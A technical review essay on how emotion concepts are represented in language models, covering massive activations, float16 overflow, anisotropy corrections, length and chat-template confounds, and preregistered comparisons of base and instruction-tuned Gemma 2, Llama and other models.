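A few coordinates with very large values can produce a shared direction. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found at most four such values among about 40,000 in a layer of Llama 2 7B. Under the usual definition, a massive activation is larger than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. These values tend to occur in the same few coordinates for every text, mostly on the first token or punctuation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) tracked them through Qwen3-4B. After a massive activation appeared, the affected token's vector kept nearly the same direction across later layers and different inputs.

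Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, tested how much models depend on massive activations by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Setting these activations to zero raised the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B on Wikipedia text from 7.3 to more than 18,000, but replacing them with their average values left it at 7.3. The model depends on the activations being large, but they carry almost no information about the particular text. In Gemma-3 1B, setting them to zero raised perplexity only from 9.8 to 10.2.

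In many models these values appear early and stay roughly constant through the middle layers, but Owen and colleagues found that the values kept rising through the layers of Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma 3 models. They suggest that the extra normalisation in Gemma's blocks may be the cause, which would fit the idea that Gemma's architecture explains some of its high anisotropy.

Some evidence also suggests that massive activations don't disappear with training. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models of 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for the answer, and the same kind of outlier reappeared inside that channel during training. The paper interprets this as a sign that the outlier has a function.

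None of this proves that a massive activation caused Jeong's 0.997. He measured at the last token, whereas massive activations are most common on the first. Owen and colleagues found them on ordinary words such as "cold" in the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, but don't report this for the 1-billion-parameter model. Splitting the average cosine into each coordinate's contribution, as *All Bark and No Bite* does for older models, would show whether a massive activation was the cause.

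### Rounding and overflow

Jeong used float16, a 16-bit format with 1,024 steps between one power of two and the next, so the steps get larger as the numbers do. Between 1 and 2 the step is about 0.001, and between 512 and 1,024 it is 0.5. If a coordinate is 800.0 for one emotion and 800.2 for another, float16 stores both as 800. Small coordinates lose almost nothing, because the step size for each coordinate depends on its own magnitude.

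Overflow does more damage. The largest number that float16 can hold is 65,504, and anything much above that becomes infinity. When the model next normalises the vector, it divides infinity by infinity and gets NaN ("not a number"). If this happens on the first token, attention can carry the NaN to every later token, making the whole layer unusable.

Float16 overflow probably explains the undefined values that Jeong found in Gemma-3 1B base from about layer 12. Unsloth, which develops fine-tuning software, reports in its guide *Gemma 3* that activations become infinite in float16, and it found values above the format's limit in Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Owen and colleagues had to run the Gemma 3 models in 32-bit arithmetic for the same reason. Activations also rise through Gemma's layers, which is consistent with a failure that starts partway up.

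Jeong described the instability as part of the base model's degenerate geometry, although he acknowledged he couldn't separate it from the effect of precision. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, got undefined values at layer 31 of 46 when he ran a much larger model, Gemma 2 27B base, in float16. That model has a well-organised emotion geometry, so overflow isn't a sign of immature geometry.

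Hollowell switched to bfloat16, which also uses 16 bits but gives more of them to range and fewer to precision. It can hold numbers up to about $10^{38}$, but between 512 and 1,024 it can represent only multiples of 4. The vectors he extracted in bfloat16 still had average cosines of at least 0.99998 with those he extracted in 32-bit arithmetic. In the later Gemma 2 study, agreement was at least 0.999994 for individual stories at all three model sizes.

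The cosine for individual stories slightly overstates their similarity, because those vectors still contain the shared direction. If the shared part were 18 times as long as the individual part, a cosine of 0.999994 would allow an error about 6% as long as the individual part, which is still small. Since float16 has finer steps than bfloat16, rounding alone probably doesn't explain the strange geometry at layer 9 of Gemma-3 1B base, where the activations were still valid. Running the model again in bfloat16 would mainly recover the missing upper layers.

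### Why rescaling an RDM cannot help

Jeong first tried to adjust each model's RDM for high anisotropy by subtracting an anisotropy-based baseline from every entry and dividing by the RDM's spread. He then showed that this adjustment cannot affect the comparison between models.

Let $x_i$ be the distances in one model and $y_i$ the distances in the other. Replace each $x_i$ with $x_i' = a x_i + b$, where $a$ is positive. The constant $b$ disappears when the mean is subtracted, so $x_i' - \bar x' = a(x_i - \bar x)$. The Pearson correlation becomes

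$$r' = \frac{a \sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{a\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}} = r$$

The order of the distances doesn't change either, so Spearman's rank correlation stays the same. Jeong suggests that a non-linear transformation of the entries could make a difference. It could change the Pearson correlation, but Spearman's, his main measure, would change only if the transformation changed the order.

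In the example above, adding the shared part turned each cosine $c$ into $(100 + c)/101$. This raised anisotropy from 0 to 0.99 but didn't change any RDM correlation, because the rescaling is linear. This holds only when the individual parts have equal lengths. When their lengths differ and the shared part is long, one minus the raw cosine is approximately proportional to the squared straight-line distance between the vectors, so the RDM reflects differences in length as well as direction.

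Centring removes the average component along a shared direction but leaves any variation along it. Suppose that the coordinate along this direction is 102 for half of a large set of emotion vectors and 98 for the other half, and that each vector also has its own part of length 1 at right angles to everything else. All the raw cosines between vectors are about 0.9999. After centring, the shared coordinate is +2 or −2, so the cosines are about 0.8 within each half and −0.8 between the halves. The vectors now seem to lie mostly along one line, even though centring has removed about 98% of the shared coordinate. Removing the shared direction entirely brings the cosines to 0.

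Something similar could explain why Gemma-3 1B base combined high anisotropy with a high RDM spread and few effective directions. The problem occurs in older models. *All Bark and No Bite* reports that after removing one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new cos similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones. After removing three coordinates from GPT-2, they explained 23%. The paper recommends standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which made cosine similarity match human judgements of word similarity more closely.

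Another remedy is to project out the dominant directions before calculating distances. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models. In the nine models whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, comparing the rank order of coordinates predicted human labels better than cosine did, by an average of 0.053 in rank correlation. Projecting out the top directions removed most of that advantage, but made little difference in models whose variance was already well spread.

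Projection can also remove useful information that lies along a dominant direction. Hollowell followed a method that reduces this risk by choosing the directions from emotionally neutral text. He found the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) of activations on 500 neutral dialogues, selected enough of them to cover half the variance, and removed those from every emotion vector. This removed 18% of the emotion vectors' variance in Gemma 2 27B base. Jeong didn't try either remedy on Gemma-3 1B base, so it remains unclear whether one would reveal an ordinary emotion geometry in that model.

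### Reading text, writing text and changing the settings

When Jeong compared the twelve models, he always had them read passages. In a second set of experiments, on the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, he kept the model fixed, changed the recipe and correlated the resulting RDMs.

| Comparison within one model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories, both in 16-bit | 0.091 | 0.355 |
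| Writing stories with two different sets of settings | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Writing stories in 16-bit or 8-bit | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading in 16-bit or writing in 8-bit | 0.409 | 0.325 |

These correlations are far lower than those between different models under the reading recipe, where the least similar pair outside Gemma had a correlation of 0.742. Two studies' results for the same model could therefore differ more than one study's results for different models.

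The second row has the lowest correlations and covers eight changes at once:

- the number of prompts
- the number of stories per prompt
- whether the model picks each token at random or always takes the most probable one
- the maximum length of the story
- the token at which the vector is recorded
- the layer
- whether the prompt uses a chat template
- the baseline subtracted from the vectors

Jeong didn't vary them one at a time, so the experiment can't show which ones matter.

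Jeong's description of this row is also inconsistent. In the text, he defines one of its two conditions as an 8-bit run, identical to the 8-bit condition in the third row, but in a figure caption he describes it as a 16-bit run. If the text were right, the second and third rows would contain the same numbers. The 16-bit description fits the results better and is consistent with his claim that precision was constant in this comparison.

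The first row doesn't isolate the effect of reading versus writing, because the two recipes also differ in their layer, token position, baseline and use of a chat template. These are among the changes that seem to matter so much in the second row. The stories also vary less than their number suggests. For every emotion, Jeong generated ten stories from each of five templates, always taking the most probable token. The same prompt should therefore produce the same story each time, leaving about five distinct stories per emotion.

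The effect of 8-bit precision is hard to isolate for a similar reason. Lower precision slightly changes the model's calculations, which can change the most probable token. Once one token differs, the rest of the story can differ too. The correlations of 0.215 and 0.527 therefore combine the direct effect of rounding with the effect of different texts. Running both versions on the same passages would separate the two effects.

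For Mistral, changing only the method gives a correlation of 0.091 and changing only the precision gives 0.215, but changing both gives 0.409. The low correlations all involve the same 16-bit writing run, which suggests that this run may be noisy. Jeong doesn't report how well a recipe agrees with itself when repeated on new prompts or passages, so a low correlation could mean that two recipes capture different structures or that at least one of them measures very little reliably.

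Jeong also gets the direction of the combined effect wrong. A higher correlation means less disagreement, so reading the last row as a measure of precision would understate the disagreement due to precision in Mistral and overstate it in Llama. He says the reverse, but he is still right that a correlation between two studies with different recipes can't be attributed to any one of the differences.

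### Longer texts look more alike

Averaging over tokens introduces a dependence on length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's vector as a shared vector $\mu$ plus random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Averaging over more tokens leaves $\mu$ unchanged but shrinks the noise. For texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

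$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

They checked this on random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, a noise level of 1 and a shared part of length 10, which gives a $\rho$ of about 41. The formula predicts a cosine of 0.02 between single tokens and 0.71 between averages over 100 tokens. The predicted cosine is 0.79 when one average covers 333 tokens and the other 100. The vectors contain no meaning, yet they look nearly isotropic or strongly anisotropic depending on how many are averaged.

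Differences in token count can substantially affect measured similarity in real models. Mitra and Kumar examined earlier claims that models trained on code represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. In four such models, differences in token count explained between 52% and 75% of the variation in how close the other languages seemed to Python. In Mistral 7B, length explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German. When CKA was used instead of cosine similarity, length explained less than 1%.

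They recommend CKA as a replacement, but their formula does not subtract column means, so a large shared direction pushes the score towards 1 whatever the texts contain. This may help explain their average CKA of 0.9997 between English and both French and German. The result shows that the score is insensitive to length, but it is weak evidence that the model represents the languages in the same way.

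The simplest way to protect a comparison of base and tuned models from differences in text length is to give both models the same texts. Length can still distort the arrangement of concepts if, for example, passages about grief are longer than passages about surprise. Matching the lengths of these passages would prevent this. In Mitra and Kumar's simple model, subtracting the shared vector before calculating cosines also removes the effect.

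### A chat template on only one side

Instruction-tuned models normally receive text inside a chat template, which adds special tokens that mark who is speaking. Gemma 3's template, as Unsloth gives it, has a start-of-text marker and a marker that opens the user's turn before the request, and markers that close that turn and open the model's after it. Base models normally receive plain text, so a researcher who gives each model its usual format changes the input as well as the weights.

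The template makes a drastic difference when vectors are taken from the last token. The last token of the plain text might be a full stop, while the last token of the templated text is part of the template and is the same for every text. The vector at that template token helps the model predict the start of a reply, while the one from the plain text helps it predict how the passage continues.

Averaging over tokens creates a different problem. Because attention runs only backwards, the template tokens that come before the text have exactly the same vectors every time. Suppose that ten of them precede a text of twenty tokens, and that the average vectors for the template and for each text all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The overall average is then one third template and two thirds text, and any two texts have cosine

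$$\frac{(1/3)^2}{(1/3)^2+(2/3)^2} = 0.2$$

Without the template, the cosine is 0. Tuning would seem to have raised anisotropy even if it had changed no weights. Centring removes the template's contribution when all the texts have the same length. If their lengths differ, the template makes up a larger share of the shorter texts, and what remains after centring still varies partly with text length.

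The start-of-text marker matters even without the rest of the template. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 2 2B and 9B only when the input included the marker. In Gemma 3, they also appeared without it but were much smaller. Some software adds the marker automatically, and Unsloth warns users not to add a second one. If only one model in a pair receives the marker, a large difference in activations could look like an effect of tuning.

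*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* avoids these problems by giving all six models the same text without a template. But text without a template is unusual input for the tuned models, so the results may not describe their geometry in conversation. Running both the base and tuned models with and without the template would separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the format.

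## Six Gemma 2 models: a preregistered comparison of size and instruction tuning

Jeong's twelve models came from five developers, so differences in size were mixed up with differences in training. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell compared models from one family, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B), using the same stories for all six. He preregistered his predictions in July 2026, before extracting vectors from five of the models. For most measures, he also preregistered an effect-size floor, the smallest difference he would treat as real. He already knew the results for the sixth model, 27B base, from his earlier replication.

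Two thirds of the way up the network, instruction tuning barely changed the arrangement of the emotions. The larger models spread the emotions over more directions, the opposite of his prediction. The words in the stories account for much of the arrangement, so it is less clear how much either result reflects emotion rather than vocabulary.

### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

The method comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations. They didn't release the stories, so Hollowell had the same model write a new set for his replication, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. The prompt forbade the emotion's name and its synonyms. He read 300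 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly depicted the right emotion.

For each Gemma model, he then took four steps:

1. Run every story through the model without a chat template, and average the residual stream from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear.
2. Average the 1,200 results for each emotion, and subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
3. Remove the directions that account for half the variance of 500 emotionally neutral dialogues, computed separately for each model.
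4. Use the vectors from the layer nearest to two thirds of the model's depth. This is layer 17 of 26 at 2B, 28 of 42 at 9B and 31 of 46 at 27B.

Hollowell then found the principal components of the 171 vectors. He correlated the emotions' positions on the first component with human ratings of valence (how pleasant the emotion is), and their positions on the second with ratings of arousal (how agitated or energetic it is). The ratings date from 1977 and cover 45 of the 171 words. He reports that Anthropic found correlations of 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

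| Model | First component's share of variance (%) | Participation ratio | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6 | 6.90 | 0.711 | 0.499 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9 | 6.88 | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| 9B base | 29.8 | 7.34 | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2 | 7.61 | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| 27B base | 26.7 | 8.39 | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3 | 8.27 | 0.772 | 0.578 |

All six models passed his test for the core emotion geometry, which required both correlations to be significant and the arousal correlation to be weaker. Even 2B base showed no sign of the disorder that Jeong reported in Gemma-3 1B.

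### Procrustes alignment

Hollowell first compared the models' tables of similarities between emotions, as in RSA, but scored each match with a cosine instead of a rank correlation. He compared the base and tuned models at each size, and every pair of sizes at the same stage of training, which made nine comparisons. The scores ran from 0.9917 to 0.9964. When he resampled the stories for a single model and compared the results, at least 95% of the scores were 0.9976 or higher. The differences between models are therefore larger than sampling noise, but very small. He had predicted that a base model would match its tuned version better than it matched a model of another size, but it did not.

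A similarity table cannot show where an individual emotion has moved. For that, Hollowell used Procrustes alignment, which rotates one model's cloud of points until it fits the other's as closely as possible. Let the rows of $A$ and $B$ be the centred positions of the same emotions in two models. The method looks for a rotation $R$, possibly with a reflection, and a scale $s$ that minimise

$$\lVert sAR - B \rVert_F^2 = s^2\lVert A\rVert_F^2 - 2s\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top A^\top B) + \lVert B\rVert_F^2, \qquad R^\top R = I$$

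Only the middle term depends on $R$, so the best rotation maximizes $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top A^\top B)$. If $A^\top B$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, the solution is $R = UV^\top$ and $s = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\lVert A\rVert_F^2$.

| Emotion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| happy | (1, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| calm | (1, −1) | (2, 2) |
| afraid | (−1, 1) | (−2, −2) |
| sad | (−1, −1) | (2, −2) |

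In this example, no emotion has the same coordinates in both models. The product $A^\top B$ has rows (0, 8) and (−8, 0), which gives a quarter turn for $R$ and a scale of 2. Rotating model A's coordinates by $R$ and doubling them reproduces model B's exactly, so the mismatch is zero. With real data, some mismatch remains, and it can be divided among the emotions.

Hollowell first used the method to align the planes formed by each model's first two components. The best rotation was never more than 2.2 degrees, so the axes in the different models already pointed almost the same way.

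He then tested whether aligning the full vectors could predict emotions left out of the fit. He fitted one rotation and scale on four fifths of the emotions, applied them to the remaining fifth, and checked whether each mapped vector landed nearest to the same emotion in the other model. All 171 did when he mapped 2B base to 27B base. Across all fifteen pairs of models, each fitted in one direction, there was one miss. None of 10,000 trials with shuffled emotion labels did as well as the real 2B-to-27B fit.

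### How much the words explain

All six models read the same stories, so shared details of the text could help the mapping. To reduce this effect, Hollowell took one model's vectors from stories on 50 of the topics and the other's from stories on the remaining 50. The share of emotions matched correctly fell to between 87% and 92%. His bag-of-words baseline, which uses only the words in the stories and not their order, matched 88% across the same split without any language model or fitted rotation. Removing the emotion names from the text didn't change the result.

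A second baseline uses the embedding table, which contains the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first block. Hollowell averaged these vectors over each story and left the rest of the method unchanged. The first component still correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 at the main layer. Correlations with arousal were only 0.13 to 0.18, and none were significant. When he fitted rotations to these vectors, every held-out emotion mapped closest to its counterpart in all thirty combinations of source and target model.

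Passing the mapping test therefore isn't evidence that two models compute emotions in the same way. If vocabulary largely determines the arrangement, the close match between base and tuned models is also to be expected, because both process the same vocabulary. They would differ much only if tuning greatly disturbed how they represent ordinary words.

The layers still change how the emotions are arranged. In his replication on 27B base, Hollowell found that the similarity table from the embeddings scored 0.882 against the one from layer 31. The layer 31 table scores above 0.99 against those of the other models he later compared it with, so each model's layers seem to change the starting arrangement in much the same way.

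*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives independent evidence that banning emotion words from stories leaves plenty of clues to the emotion. Stories about grief share vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears. Barenholtz used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. He averaged them over stories about 12 emotions, using stories that another researcher had generated with Anthropic's prompt. On held-out topics, he could use these averages to identify the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. Vectors built only from the emotions' names were right 28% to 33% of the time.

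Barenholtz acknowledges that averaged word vectors can't account for every result. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to dangerous levels, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell. Word averages can't easily explain this result because almost none of the words change. Hollowell's six-model study includes no comparable test, but others have tried a closer one on Gemma 2 9B, using vignettes without emotional vocabulary.

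### What tuning changed

Instruction tuning raised the valence correlation by 0.054 at 2B, 0.062 at 9B and 0.052 at 27B. It lowered the arousal correlation at every size, by 0.083 on average, although Hollowell had predicted a rise. Both changes are smaller than his threshold of 0.15, so he recorded them as null results.

The floor comes from the standard error for the difference between two correlations. Fisher's transformation of a correlation, $z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For two independent samples of 45 emotions, the standard error of the difference is

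$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{45-3}} \approx 0.22$$

which corresponds to about 0.14 for correlations near 0.6. Hollowell rounded this up to 0.15. But the base and tuned models are not scored on independent samples. The same 45 words and ratings apply to both, so much of the error is shared and cancels when one correlation is subtracted from the other.

Hollowell recognised this and ran another analysis, which he had not preregistered. He resampled the 45 emotions 2,000 times, applying each sample to every model. The 95% interval for the average change was 0.030 to 0.091 for valence and −0.129 to −0.045 for arousal. Both exclude zero, so tuning probably has a small, consistent effect on these 45 emotions, and the preregistered result shows only that the effect is small.

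The effects of size and tuning don't fit a single scale of maturity. Tuning strengthened the link between the first component and valence about equally at all three sizes, while going from 2B to 27B strengthened it by only 0.01. For arousal, tuning and size seemed to have opposite effects.

### Arousal and a rounding choice at 2B

From 2B to 27B, the arousal correlation rose by 0.168 in the base models and 0.215 in the tuned ones. Both increases exceed the floor, but neither was significant in the preregistered test. Much of the trend depends on how Hollowell rounded a layer number. Two thirds of 26 layers is 17.33, so he used layer 17 for the 2B models and registered layer 18 as a check. In the 2B base model, the correlation was 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. With layer 18 for the 2B models, the rise from 2B to 27B shrinks to 0.012 in the base models and 0.119 in the tuned ones.

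A single block is unlikely to have added that much information about arousal. When two principal components account for similar amounts of variance, as the second and third do here (13.4% and 11.6% in 27B base), a small change in the vectors can rotate the components within the plane they form. If arousal lies halfway between them, it correlates only moderately with each, even though it lies fully in that plane.

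Hollowell's figures support this explanation. The second and third components together have a correlation with arousal of between 0.725 and 0.750 in all six models. In 2B base at layer 17, the second component alone gives 0.499 and the two together give about 0.725, so arousal is split about evenly between them. In 27B base, the second component alone accounts for most of the correlation. The figures also suggest that tuning mainly moved arousal between components. In 2B tuned, the second component's correlation is only 0.363, the lowest of the six, but the two components together predict arousal about as well as in the other models.

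The component that best matches arousal also depends on the choice of emotions. When Hollowell recalculated the components from only the 45 rated emotions, the third component was the best match in all six models. He had found a similar dependence in his replication, where he did not count arousal as replicated even though its correlation of 0.67 almost equalled Claude's.

### Guilt, regret and vengefulness

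A few emotions could move far even if the overall arrangement stayed stable, so Hollowell aligned the first two components of each base model with those of its tuned version and measured how far each emotion had moved. At every size, "regretful" was among the five of the 171 emotions that moved most, "guilty" was among the top six, and "remorseful" was among the top thirteen. The full rankings at 2B and 27B correlated at 0.81. "Vindictive", "vengeful" and "spiteful" took the top three places at 27B but not at the smaller sizes.

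Hollowell tested whether training an assistant particularly affects moral emotions about oneself, such as shame, pride and guilt, and found no detectable effect. Only seven of the eight emotions on the list had the data needed for the analysis, so the test could have missed a large effect.

Some of the movement may come from mixing between the second and third components. If tuning tilts the second component towards the third, emotions with extreme values on the third will appear to move most, even if their full vectors have hardly changed. The same emotions would then rank highest for movement at every model size. Measuring displacement with the full vectors instead of two components would test this.

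### The last two layers of 27B

The largest effect of tuning in the study is in the final layers of the 27B model. Hollowell measured the disagreement between the base and tuned models as one minus the correlation between their similarity tables. It was 0.006 at layer 43, 0.088 at layer 44, and 0.176 at layer 45, the last layer.

Most of the change comes from an odd shift in the base model's last two layers. Its arrangement of emotions stays nearly constant through the upper half of the network until then, and the valence correlation falls by 0.24 between layers 43 and 45. In the tuned model the shift is much milder and the valence correlation doesn't fall. Hollowell extracted the base model's top layers twice more, with different random seeds, and found the same shift both times.

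On a preregistered measure averaged over the three sizes, tuning appeared to make the geometry more stable across the upper half of the network, by 0.0142 against a floor of 0.01. The difference disappeared when layer 45 of the 27B model was excluded. Measuring only the last layer, as Li and colleagues mostly do, could therefore show a substantial effect of tuning in 27B, while measuring layer 31 would show almost none.

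### How emotions are arranged and how active they are

The similarity between two emotion vectors doesn't depend on how strongly the model activates either one in a given situation. Take the activity of an emotion on a text to be the dot product $h \cdot v_c$ of the text's representation and the emotion's vector. Suppose post-training adds the same vector $\delta$ to every representation. The emotion vectors stay the same, because $\delta$ cancels when the overall average is subtracted:

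$$v_c' = (\bar h_c + \delta) - (b + \delta) = v_c, \qquad (h + \delta)\cdot v_c = h\cdot v_c + \delta\cdot v_c$$

But activity changes by $\delta \cdot v_c$. If $\delta$ points towards "reflective", the model becomes more reflective by this measure on every text, even though the arrangement stays the same.

Anthropic reports this kind of change in activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where post-training made "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and high-intensity emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Anthropic concluded that the emotion vectors are inherited from pretraining and that post-training shapes how they activate. But as Hollowell points out, the researchers assumed that the directions had stayed the same. They applied the post-trained model's vectors to both versions of Claude instead of extracting a separate set from the base model. His comparison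 of base and tuned Gemma models supports that assumption in a different family, at least at two thirds of the models' depth.

Tuning changed the activity of emotions differently in Gemma than in Claude. At 27B, Hollowell found that tuning lowered "nostalgic", "regretful", "guilty" and "reflective" on neutral dialogues, and raised "resigned", "docile", "nervous" and "anxious". Across all the emotions, the changes at the three sizes correlated with Claude's at −0.24, 0.23 and 0.03. The changes also varied between Gemma models, with a correlation of 0.54 between 2B and 9B but only 0.23 between 2B and 27B.

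The comparison with Claude is rough because Anthropic measured activity just before the assistant replies, while Hollowell averaged it over the text of a dialogue. He later measured the 27B model just before the reply too, using twelve scenarios. He first predicted that tuning would lower five named emotions, including "guilty" and "regretful". All five fell, but the combined result for the three main ones narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056), so he recorded the prediction as unsupported.

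### Size and distillation

The first component's share of the variance fell by 4.9 percentage points from 2B to 27B in the base models and by 4.6 in the tuned ones. Both drops exceeded the one-point threshold, whereas Hollowell had predicted a slight increase with size. The participation ratio rose from about 7 to more than 8. This fits the trend in Jeong's sample, where emotion vectors occupied more directions in the larger models.

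The extra directions don't seem to have made the emotions much easier to tell apart. Hollowell assigned each held-out story to whichever of the 171 emotions had the nearest average vector. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points from 2B to 27B in the base models and fell by 0.3 points in the tuned ones.

The models also differed in how they were trained. Google trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation from a larger model, and trained 27B from scratch. This difference can't explain the whole trend, because the first component's share already falls from 2B to 9B, by 1.8 points in the base versions and 2.7 in the tuned ones. Those two models may still differ in ways other than size, such as the amount of text they were trained on.

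Distillation and size are equally good explanations for another of Hollowell's results. He passed each emotion vector through the model's final normalisation and output weights to score each of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and recorded the rank of the emotion's own word. At the first layer of the 2B and 9B models, the median rank was between 3,700 and 5,100. In both 27B models it started near 128,000, no better than chance, and first entered the top 10,000 at layer 23, halfway through the model. If early readability were a sign of maturity, the largest models would be the least mature. The result may also depend on the method, because the output weights are designed for use on the final layer.

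### Apertus and Gemma 4

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to Apertus 8B and to Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from a later Gemma generation. Both are instruction-tuned, so the study can't show what tuning changed. Each model wrote only nine stories per emotion and also read the other's stories.

The strongest correlation between the first component and valence was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma 4, but the two models reached these values at different depths. In Apertus, the correlation stayed at or below about 0.1 from layer 2 to layer 17 of 32, then rose sharply over the next few layers. In Gemma 4, it peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on the stories, and fell sharply at layer 17.

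The correlation for arousal depended on which model had written the stories. It never rose above 0.21 in either model with stories by Apertus, but it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma 4 with stories by Gemma 4. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the Gemma stories contain more cues to arousal. Hollowell used only stories written by Claude for all six models, so his results don't show how much their arousal axis would change with stories by another model.

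These results also raise a problem for choosing layers by a fixed fraction of depth. Hollowell's two-thirds rule would select layer 21 in Apertus, where van der Ben and colleagues report valence correlations of 0.69 and 0.57 for the two sets of stories. In Gemma 4 it would select layer 28, where the correlations are 0.02 and 0.10. Gemma 4 would then seem to have almost no valence axis, even though its peak correlation is higher than that of Apertus. Gemma 4's overall arrangement of emotions changes much less across layers, with a CKA of at least 0.73 between any two, so layer 28 may still encode valence in a component other than the first.

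## Emotion without emotion words: opposite results in Llama and Gemma

Word counts alone could identify most of the emotions in Hollowell's stories, even though the stories never named them. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, used short vignettes that convey an emotion only through a situation and people's behaviour, and compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. After tuning, Llama 3 8B grouped texts more by emotion and less by writing style. Gemma 2 9B did the reverse, and Llama 3.2 1B hardly changed. However, Keeman may have measured the base and tuned models at very different layers, which could explain the whole contrast.

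### The vignettes and the probes

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote twelve vignettes for each of eight emotions, four in each of three topic areas. For grief, the topics are a bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. One vignette describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate, a photo and a small urn. He compared these 96 vignettes with 80 crowdsourced texts that contain words such as "furious" and "devastated". He also wrote 96 neutral texts as controls.

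He placed each text in a prompt that asks for its emotion, after two worked examples, and recorded the vector at the colon following the word "Answer". He then trained linear probes on these vectors and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random text with a given property above a random text without it. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. (Keeman gives the chance level for eight emotions as 0.125, but that is the chance level for accuracy.)

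Probes distinguished emotional from neutral vignettes with an AUROC of at least 0.999 in all six models. A probe on the tuned 1-billion-parameter model classed none of 24 vivid but neutral descriptions as emotional, so it wasn't just detecting vivid writing. Probes trained to identify the specific emotion scored at least 0.999 on the keyword-rich texts. On the vignettes, they scored 0.933 to 0.954 in the 1-billion-parameter models and 0.981 to 0.989 in the larger ones, so the larger models depended less on emotion words.

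These scores don't rule out help from vocabulary. Keeman checked the vignettes against lists of emotion words, which would not include a word like "urn". His cross-validation also didn't keep topics separate, so a probe could learn from one bereavement vignette and then recognise another.

### Silhouette scores and the grief test

The silhouette score measures how well a set of labels matches the clusters in a cloud of points. For text $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other texts with its label, and $b_i$ its average distance to the texts in the nearest group with a different label. Then

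$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the score is the average over all texts. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap, and it is negative if texts tend to lie closer to another group than to their own. Keeman calculated it once with the eight emotions as labels and once with the two sets of texts, keyword-rich and vignette.

His permutation test checks whether vignettes about the same emotion resemble each other even when their topics differ. For grief, he compares the average cosine similarity between grief vignettes on different topics with the average between grief vignettes and vignettes about other emotions on related topics. He then shuffles the emotion labels many times to see how large a gap arises by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one.

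| Model, base → tuned | Emotion silhouette | Text-set silhouette | Grief test (p) | Emotion probe on vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.042 → 0.040 | 0.108 → 0.129 | 0.552 → 0.676 | 0.954 → 0.933 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.044 → 0.091 | 0.117 → 0.066 | 0.188 → 0.006 | 0.988 → 0.981 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.089 → 0.038 | 0.072 → 0.133 | 0.004 → 0.080 | 0.989 → 0.987 |

All the silhouettes are low. A score of 0.091 means that texts are roughly 9% closer to their own emotion than to the nearest other one. Keeman describes a model as organised by emotion when its emotion silhouette is higher than its text-set silhouette, but that comparison favours the text sets because the emotion score uses the nearest of seven other groups, which lowers $b_i$, while the text-set score has only one other group. Comparing the same score before and after tuning avoids this problem.

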